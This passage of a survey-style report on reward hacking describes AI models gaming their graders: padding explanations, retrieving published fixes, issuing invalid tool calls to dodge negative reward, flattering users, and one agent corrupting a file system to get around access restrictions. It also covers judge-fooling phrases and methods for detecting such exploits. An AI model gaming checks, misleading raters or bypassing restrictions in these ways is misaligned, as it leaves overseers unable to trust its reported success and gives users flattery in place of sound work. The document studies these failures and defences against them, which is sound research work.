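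Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of the failure. They started with 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a worked solution and were labeled incorrect. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It had not simply become stricter, since its kappa with the human verdicts was .90. None of the ten responses was in the training data, although the added sentences were similar in kind. The test used fixed responses, whereas a policy that trains against the new judge can keep trying others. When the researchers searched a large collection of text for phrases similar to the known ones, they found several that also fooled GPT-4o, one of them on half of the arithmetic questions.

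Another fix was to remove the question from the judge's template, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on arithmetic and from 54.0% to zero on competition mathematics. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. This would explain why removing the question helps, and why the Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion.

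Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was less reliable. On arithmetic, this raised the false-positive rate from 87.6% to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. A majority vote can make an error more consistent when most of the verdicts share it.

### An exploit of one part of a verifier

Graders that combine exact rules with a language model are harder to fool, but training can still produce agents that exploit tasks where the rules check little. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out errands on a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or rescheduling a viewing. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of required actions. It uses a program to check details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied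 to, and a language model to judge whether free text, such as the content of a message, is equivalent to the required version.

When the team used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only action that counts is sending the answer to the user. The agent filled that message with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. Froger and colleagues added a second, task-independent check in which the judge assesses the message's style. In follow-up experiments this ended the exploit, and they saw no further reward hacking.

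The account of the exploit is short and qualitative, so it doesn't show how often the agent used it or how much true success changed. But the design of the verifier suggests which transfer tests could have caught it. Another search task, with a different user and contacts, would have sent the message to the same judge. A task that required the agent to move three calendar events would have triggered the exact checks, which code in a message would not have satisfied. Changing the task can therefore work as a channel perturbation when the new task uses a different part of the grader.

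On 450 hand-labeled runs, the published verifier agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. A judge without the exact checks agreed 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. These figures support the combined design, but they may overstate how reliable it is as a reward, as with the robot graders.

### Observed and true reward at every step

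Researchers who study fallible graders can usually measure true reward only occasionally. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute it for every response. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the kind of data involved. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so the program can check them all. It finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set.

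Let E be the set of features that the model cites, U the set of features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and m any one of those reasons. The true reward combines precision p and recall q:

$$p = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad q = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

with deductions for a response that is too long or states the wrong decision. One of the flawed graders, the sufficiency grader, checks only how far the cited features guarantee the decision. Suppose three features are responsible. A model that cites exactly those three gets 1 from both the flawed grader and the true reward. A model that cites them along with five irrelevant ones still gets 1 from the flawed grader, but its precision is 3/8 and its true reward is only about .55.

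The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of flawed grader and, as a control, against the true reward. The exact program also scored every response. To vary the environment as well, they trained the model on twelve sets of rules and tested it on four others. The model's true reward before training was .731.

| Grader used in training | True reward on new rules | Grader's own score at the end of training |
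|---|---|---|
| True reward (two runs) | .838, .905 | .932, .887 |
| Sufficiency (two runs) | .667, .639 | 1.000, .988 |
| Recall only | .692 | 1.000 |
| Correct decision only | .714 | 1.000 |
| Random errors in 15% of features (two runs) | .678, .648 | .515, .346 |
| Outdated rules (two runs) | .875, .840 | .619, .458 |
| Language model judge | .865 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from checks during training, not from the 96 test explanations, so only large differences between the columns are informative. Under the sufficiency grader, the model learned to pad its explanations, and in one run the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. On the 96 test explanations, the other sufficiency run averaged .940 by its own grader, while its true reward had fallen to .667, below the starting level. An ordinary transfer test would have made the model seem to explain unfamiliar rules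 almost perfectly.

A flawed grader doesn't always produce an exploit. The grader with outdated rules gave scores that were much too low but mostly ranked the responses correctly, and training depends mainly on the ranking. The language model judge also did no measurable harm, though only one run used it. The grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every response full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

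### Errors that over-reward and errors that under-reward

Arunkumar and colleagues call a grader optimistic if its scores are above the true reward on average, and pessimistic if they are below. They measured each grader's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two responses, before comparing it with the damage, meaning the true reward that a run lost relative to the control. If u is the share of training steps in which the responses received different scores, the damage was roughly

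$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with β equal to 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For example, with s = .2 and u = .5, an optimistic grader would cost about .18 and a pessimistic one about .08. Their explanation is that an optimistic grader pays for a bad behavior that the model can reach, so training heads there. A pessimistic grader marks down good responses, which wastes part of the signal but gives training no particular bad behavior to aim for.

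A grader that scores too low can do as much total damage as one that scores too high. The runs with random errors in 15% of features ended with about the same true reward as the sufficiency runs, because those errors affected every step. The noisy grader's scores of .515 and .346 would have prompted a developer to investigate, whereas the sufficiency grader gave near-perfect scores to explanations that were slightly worse.

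The direction of these effects replicated more consistently than their size. The team repeated the experiment with other software, a second model and several training settings. Training on the sufficiency grader reduced true reward relative to the control in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was between .017 and .096, compared with .218 in the original experiment, and none of the team's planned explanations accounted for the gap. Optimistic graders again did more damage per unit of error, 3.2 times as much, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. In one model, the padding did significant harm only after the researchers made the model better at the task, which suggests that a model needs some skill before it can exploit this flaw.

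They also tested trained models on five real access-control policies with features the models had never seen. The model from the sufficiency runs still cited nearly everything. Its recall was .965 and its precision was .702, tied for the lowest of any model tested. Yet its F₁ score was the highest, at .779, compared with .740 and .745 for two models trained on the true reward. These differences are within the margin of error, but F₁ doesn't reveal the excess citations because they lower the score only slightly on these policies. A developer who looks only at the overall score can miss a bad habit in a new environment, even when an exact formula computes that score.

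### Raters with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment on human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

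Slower, more thorough graders determined true success. In the reading task, the standard was the consensus of three to five people with no time limit. In the programming task, a program had to pass the full set of tests, 34 on average. During training, the reward came from substitutes for the raters. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on general comparisons of chatbots and one on judgments of similar answers and arguments. The programming task rewarded a program that passed the two easiest tests.

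| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' false-positive rate before | Raters' false-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Less effort by the raters doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes for the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds instead of 540).

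The experiment varied the questions within each task but did not test a trained model on a new task. It did change the grader, since the raters did not supply the training reward, and the exploit still worked. In the programming task, it worked because both graders relied on simple tests. The training reward consisted of such tests, and a pilot study had shown that raters typically wrote two or three of them. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test a rater wrote, while those from the original model usually failed the first. A new grader that checks for the same things as the old one may accept the same exploits.

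### Was the training realistic?

The result is widely cited as evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

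Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain on the other two rewards.

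It isn't clear which correction mattered. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many developers cut long inputs, and that a reward model without the story simulates a rater with no time to read it.

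The measured increase in false positives still holds for the models that the raters saw, but the critique weakens the inference from those models to typical training. The critique also gives an example of an improved reward channel, although the policy received more information at the same time. Once the policy had access to the correct answer and the grader could check it, answering correctly became the easier way to score well.

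### A preference for agreement

Raters can reward the wrong thing even when they have all the information they need. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user appears to believe, even if it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy more common.

They begin with the standard way to turn comparisons into a reward. If raters prefer an agreeing response a to a correcting response c with probability P, the reward model learns rewards r that satisfy

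$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = r_a - r_c$$

Averaging the second equation over all such pairs shows that agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds favor it. In that case, the exponential tilt from the drawer experiment implies that gentle training makes agreement more common. As in the Beam equation, the shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the share of responses that agreed before training.

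Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs even when the average log-odds of that preference are negative. Suppose they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is outrageous. The log-odds are about .41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −.09. Gentle training would then reduce agreement.

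Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They took factual questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken belief or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar across question sets and reward models, so varying either would not have removed the problem.

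They then increased the optimization pressure by generating more responses to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This procedure involved no training, but a model that had gone through preference training was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

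Raters here reward agreement with whatever the user believes, so the same reward model can give a higher score to endorsing a claim when one user believes it and to denying it when another user doesn't. A language model can therefore keep exploiting the reward when the topic changes, as long as users reveal what they think. But the reward model scored responses that corrected the user higher on most prompts, so a transfer test that happened to sample those prompts would make the language model look honest.

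Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test the penalty in training. The method needs a detector for both stated and implied agreement, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

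## Records from production training, deployed systems and benchmark audits

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could compare the flawed grader with a second, better measure of success. Companies that train models for release often lack such a measure and tend to discover exploits when somebody notices odd behavior. Their accounts show which exploits appear when nobody has planted a flaw, but are harder to interpret.

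### Coding agents that look up the answer

Developers make many coding tasks from old bugs. They restore an open-source project to its state before a bug was fixed, ask an AI agent to fix it, and then run the project's tests. The original fix still exists in later versions of the project, on the web, and sometimes in leftover files on the agent's machine. The tests check only the finished code, so an agent that copies the published fix earns the same reward as one that works out a fix itself.

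*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which documents Xiaomi's training of a language model, gives examples from five projects, including a plotting library, an astronomy package and a web framework. In each case, the agent looked for a newer version of the project or a record of the original fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar shortcuts in two training environments and two benchmarks.

Retrieving a published fix still works in a new project if the environment again makes a fix available and the reward channel cannot detect where the code came from. A developer can therefore expose this shortcut by changing the environment, but only if the change removes access to the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes such a test at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. An auditing agent found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on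 SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply. Switching to another project with a published fix would probably not have exposed the shortcut.

When developers block one shortcut, agents often find another. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) records many new shortcuts late in training, when agents tried to reconnect their copy of a project to the public one. The developers blocked such commands, inspected attempts by hand and concluded that they had effectively eliminated the problem. Three months later, the Qwen team reviewed attempts by a different model in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team had already deleted later changes from the project histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but the agents still looked up external fixes in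 7% of attempts and retrieved parts of existing solutions in 4%. The models and safeguards differed, so the two findings don't conflict, but the second is a reason not to rely on the first for newer models.

The Qwen team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored what agents did during each attempt instead of checking only the final code. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of passes that relied on an exploit fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same attempts, as their names suggest, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, and a developer who watched only the total would have thought the model had become worse.

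*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, and reports that agents there searched for answers in similar ways. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down while trying to get around the restriction. The engineers concluded that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

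### Exploits of the reward code

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two exploits that did not involve leaked answers. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format. In one exploit, it learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training code originally discarded any example that contained one.

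A small calculation shows why this paid. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the model succeeds with probability p. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)(-1) = 2p - 1$$

while a discarded attempt counts for 0. The broken call is the better choice whenever p is less than one half. Nothing in this calculation depends on the user, the project or the programming language, so the trick would have passed a transfer test across all of them. Cursor removed it by counting broken calls as failures.

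In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function. A single clarifying question is often reasonable, so a reviewer who read a few conversations could easily have missed the pattern.

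Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for exploits that inconvenience users, but users have much less reason to complain about exploits that please them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the update's several changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

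OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed sets of test questions, had generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who received the new version with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease.

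After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed its mind about the new version. Late on April 27 it altered the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had the same weakness as a transfer test with a shared grader. Real users bring many topics to ChatGPT, so the model faced a wide range of environments. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the thumbs ratings were also the new reward signal. If training had taught the model to earn approval through flattery, the flattery would have improved the test results for the same reason it raised the training reward.

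Testing the new version on more users would have given a more precise estimate of how many approved of it, but would not have shown whether they approved of good advice or of flattery. If 55% of users prefer the new version, a test with 1,000 users measures this share to within about 3 percentage points, and a test with a million users measures it to within about 0.1. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and even unanimous approval from all of them would not have shown which of the two they liked.

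The expert testers were few and their objection was vague, but they were a different kind of grader. They had studied OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, and judged the model partly against it, so their unease was more informative than more favorable ratings would have been. OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them. It promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to block releases over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

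OpenAI's accounts do not firmly attribute the problem to the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account compares the update with a model trained without the new signal. The explanation is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues found a similar preference for agreement in other reward models.

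### How a taste for goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause of a more harmless habit in greater detail. Its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The first clue was that the mentions clustered in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. These figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

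The investigators then compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words. The reward signal OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. A developer who tested whether goblins still scored well on a different topic would usually have found that they did.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. The company thinks later training spread the habit further, especially where it reused the model's own answers as examples. GPT-5.5, which began training before anyone had found the cause, also favored goblins, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. A behavior can therefore appear in settings where the flawed reward never applied, so its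 presence there isn't evidence that it was legitimate.

The source of the goblins is more certain than the cause of the GPT-4o failure because it rests on a comparison of answers to the same problem. How the goblins spread is less certain, since OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared.

### Weak graders and exploited graders

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing tool that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a task. It mostly exploited flaws in the scoring machinery that affected nearly every task at once. Because BenchJack was instructed to look for exploits, its results show that the benchmarks can be exploited, not that ordinary models exploit them.

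Auditors can only find out what models do by reading records of the models' attempts. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent received full credit without showing the intended ability. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the record contains evidence of a concrete way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

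Many unearned passes do not meet this standard. In one, an agent wrote seven working tests and received full credit, even though it put them in a new file and the rubric required an existing one. In another, an agent claimed that an artwork was number 17 on a list, even though the page it had retrieved contained no list entries. The grader was too weak in both cases, but neither record showed the agent trying to exploit the weakness. Another case did meet all three conditions: an agent fetched the original version of the file it had to write and copied details from it.

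The distinction changes the picture on SWE-bench Pro. The table counts tasks that each model passed, after matching tasks within each company's models.

| Model | Passed tasks | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

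GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the same 104 tasks, so their pass rates were identical. The older model mostly benefited from a lenient grader, while the newer one mostly exploited access to information it should not have had. These problems need different solutions, because a stricter grader would reject incomplete work but still accept a perfect copy of the official fix.

The figures for the newest models are much lower. Luo, Luu and colleagues do not attribute this to better alignment, because they did not equalize the models' access to project histories and the internet. Selection also affects the figures, because only passed tasks are counted and a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it. But Fable 5 had 24 violations on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so selection explains only a small part of the difference between these two models.

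Distinguishing a weak grader from an exploited one depends on judging what the agent knew. When two of the researchers independently sorted 39 attempts into the three categories, they agreed on 31, and one was consistently harsher. Their automated judges matched them on all 31, which were presumably the easier cases. A violation requires a knowing choice, so the term is also narrower than "exploit" as used here. The simulated hand in front of the camera did not knowingly deceive anyone, so it would count as an unearned pass but not as a violation.

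### Undetected exploits and uncertain causes

An audit counts the exploits that it detects. If it detects a share r of them, then

$$\text{share detected} = r \times \text{true share}$$

The MiMo team logged confirmed exploits in less than 2% of attempts throughout its final training run. If its audits caught half of all exploits, the true share would be below 4%, and if they caught one in ten, it could be as high as 20%. The team's record of the run does not include the fraction of exploits that the audits caught. Before training, the team had an agent search the environments for weaknesses, and it found many that no model had used in earlier training. The team repaired the environments until the agent could find no more, which makes a large hidden share less likely. But the team also set the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero during training. This discourages only the exploits that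 the audits recognize, so the logged share could stay low while undetected exploits became more common.

Even when auditors detect a behavior, its correlation with success can be misleading. In the Qwen team's review, agents tampered with the testing software in 8% of attempts, and 41% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% of attempts overall. Tampering may not have caused the lower pass rate, since agents may have tampered mainly when a task was too hard for them and would have failed even more often without it. Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks with and without the opportunity to tamper.

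Controlled experiments can measure what such records leave out. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four open models on 1,461 programming problems. A leaky grader supplied the reward for passing, and a strict grader scored the same programs without affecting training. For n programs, the two pass rates are

$$\rho_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j E_{\text{leaky}}(s_j, C_j), \qquad \rho_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j E_{\text{strict}}(s_j, C_j)$$

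where each grader E returns 1 if program sⱼ passes the test cases Cⱼ and 0 if it doesn't. If every program that passes the strict grader also passes the leaky one, ρ_L − ρ_S is the share of programs that passed only because of the leak, whether or not an auditor would have spotted them. The researchers got this precision by choosing the flaw themselves. They also gave the models information about it, either in their instructions or in earlier training documents, so the rate at which these models cheat is a poor guide to the rate in a production run where nobody has described the flaw.

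## Re-scoring the same behavior after altering what the grader sees or checks

When researchers score the same programs with a leaky grader and a strict one, any difference between the scores must come from the graders. A developer can do the same with any recorded behavior by changing what the grader receives or the rule it applies, scoring the recording again and comparing the two scores. A real skill can fail a transfer test because it is fragile, but fragility can't affect re-scoring, since the system doesn't have to do anything new.

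The developer doesn't need to know the correct score either. Software testers call this method metamorphic testing: they run a program on related inputs and check whether a relation that should hold between the outputs does hold (see the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, a program that labels the mood of a sentence should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, the program has a fault, even if the tester never decided which label was right. The relation has to suit the quality the grader scores. Adding relevant detail to a text should lower its score for concision but raise its score for coverage if the detail was missing before (*SANE*, 2026).

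To look for an exploit, the developer needs a change that lowers the exploit's score and leaves the score of a real success about the same.

### Putting the other drawers back

In the drawer experiment, the visual grader Robometer gave high scores to runs that opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues reasoned that these runs earned their scores by moving an object the instruction did not name, so they removed that movement from the images. After each simulated run, their procedure was as follows:

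1. Load the simulator state stored for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores.
2. Return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. In the drawer task, these are the upper and lower drawers.
3. Leave the robot and the middle drawer as they were.
4. Render the eight frames again from the same camera.
5. Give the new frames to the same Robometer model with the same instruction, and use its estimate of success at the last frame as the reward.

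They first re-scored runs from the initial policies, before any training on the new reward.

| Runs | Average score, original frames | Average score, other objects put back |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | .64 | .61 |
| Wrong-drawer failures | .61 | .19 |
| All drawer runs | .32 | .27 |
| Stacked the right cube | .55 | .55 |
| Stacked the wrong cube | .67 | .01 |

The scores of real successes hardly changed. The drawer averages imply that the remaining failures scored about .20 on the new frames, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned more than achieving nothing. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted before training that the new reward would not make these failures more common.

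They then trained three policies on each task with the re-rendered reward, along with controls. The stacking runs used the arrangement in which training on the original reward had led mostly to wrong-cube stacks.

| Task and reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking, before training (128 runs) | 24 | 26 |
| Stacking, other objects put back | 102 to 106 | 0 |
| Stacking, rendered again without putting anything back | 1 to 29 | 47 to 91 |
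| Drawer, before training (512 runs) | 88 | 72 |
| Drawer, other objects put back | 159 to 162 | 72 to 92 |
| Drawer, rendered again without putting anything back | 145 | 133 |
| Drawer, no reward if another object moved | 25 | 29 |

On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. Training on how far the middle drawer actually opened produced similar changes. On the real arm, the three new policies had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original frames. Success rates were about the same. The hardware result is slightly weaker evidence than a fully randomized comparison would provide, because the new policies ran after the others instead of alternating with them.

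The improvement came from putting the objects back. Rendering the frames again could have changed the scores by itself, for example through small differences in the images, so the team also rendered the unchanged scene a second time as a control. Training still produced many wrong-object failures in that control.

Another control kept Robometer's score only if no unnamed object had moved more than one millimeter. This rule removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer, but it also removes the reward for 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, because they nudged another drawer too far. Training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25. Re-rendering avoids this problem because it removes the nudge from the images but still shows the middle drawer open.

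The method needs a simulator that can restore the scene and an instruction that names everything that matters. If a robot were told to make room for a plate and moved some cups to do it, putting the unnamed cups back would erase a real success. The method also wouldn't detect a hand that only appears to grasp the object named in the instruction, because the method leaves that object where it is.

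### Renaming the trains after the model has answered

A similar method works for text. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions.

In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that only checks whether the answer assigns each train the right direction accepts both answers.

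Helff and colleagues take the finished answer and check it again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works. The list fails, because it refers to trains that no longer exist. If V is 1 when the verifier accepts an answer H and 0 when it doesn't, and Φ(T) is the renamed version of puzzle T, the answer is a shortcut when

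$$V(H, T) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V(H, \Phi(T)) = 0$$

The developer has to rename the trains after the model answers. If the developer renamed them before asking the model to solve the puzzle, this would be a transfer test, and the model could pass by listing the new names. Listing works in any new puzzle, however different the trains, as long as the verifier checks only their directions.

The team tested models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table counts shortcuts, out of 250 puzzles in each column.

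| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortcuts were concentrated in hard puzzles, and almost three quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano found a real rule 3% of the time and GPT-5 found one 50% of the time. The verifier that accepts lists would have scored GPT-5 Nano at about 77% and GPT-5 at about 50%, making the much weaker model look far better.

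With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83 in total (the paper's text gives 84). Its share of real rules on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% to 23% to 44%, so some of the extra computation went into finding real rules.

Eight other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues believe that these models, unlike those in the table, were not trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. But the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Two Olmo models that did have this training also took no shortcuts.

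A controlled experiment provides better evidence about the cause. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, one against the lenient verifier, which accepts lists, and the other against the renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The lenient verifier's score then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run per verifier, but the comparison shows that training against the lenient verifier can produce the shortcut.

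All these results come from a single kind of puzzle, in which names carry no meaning. The test would be harder to apply where names matter, as in history questions. The test also misses some shortcuts. For example, a model could describe each eastbound train by its full combination of colors and lengths, and this description would still hold after renaming even though it is hardly more general than a list.

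### Running stronger tests on accepted patches

A developer can also change the grader's rule without changing its input. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

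One task involved passing a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original test used only text passwords. Twenty-five patches did not convert other values to text, and they failed when a new test supplied a non-text password.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to write tests for the parts of the code that each repair affects. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and new tests to catch those patches. Using the wrong patches raised the number of tasks with at least one newly rejected patch from 198 to 251.

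Stronger tests can also reject correct work. For example, a test may require the exact error message in the official patch when another message would do just as well. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found overly specific tests in 53, and corrected those tests before counting the rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the count from 2,184 to 1,683. About a tenth of the tasks account for almost a quarter of the rejections, so the total depends noticeably on how well the team corrected the tests.

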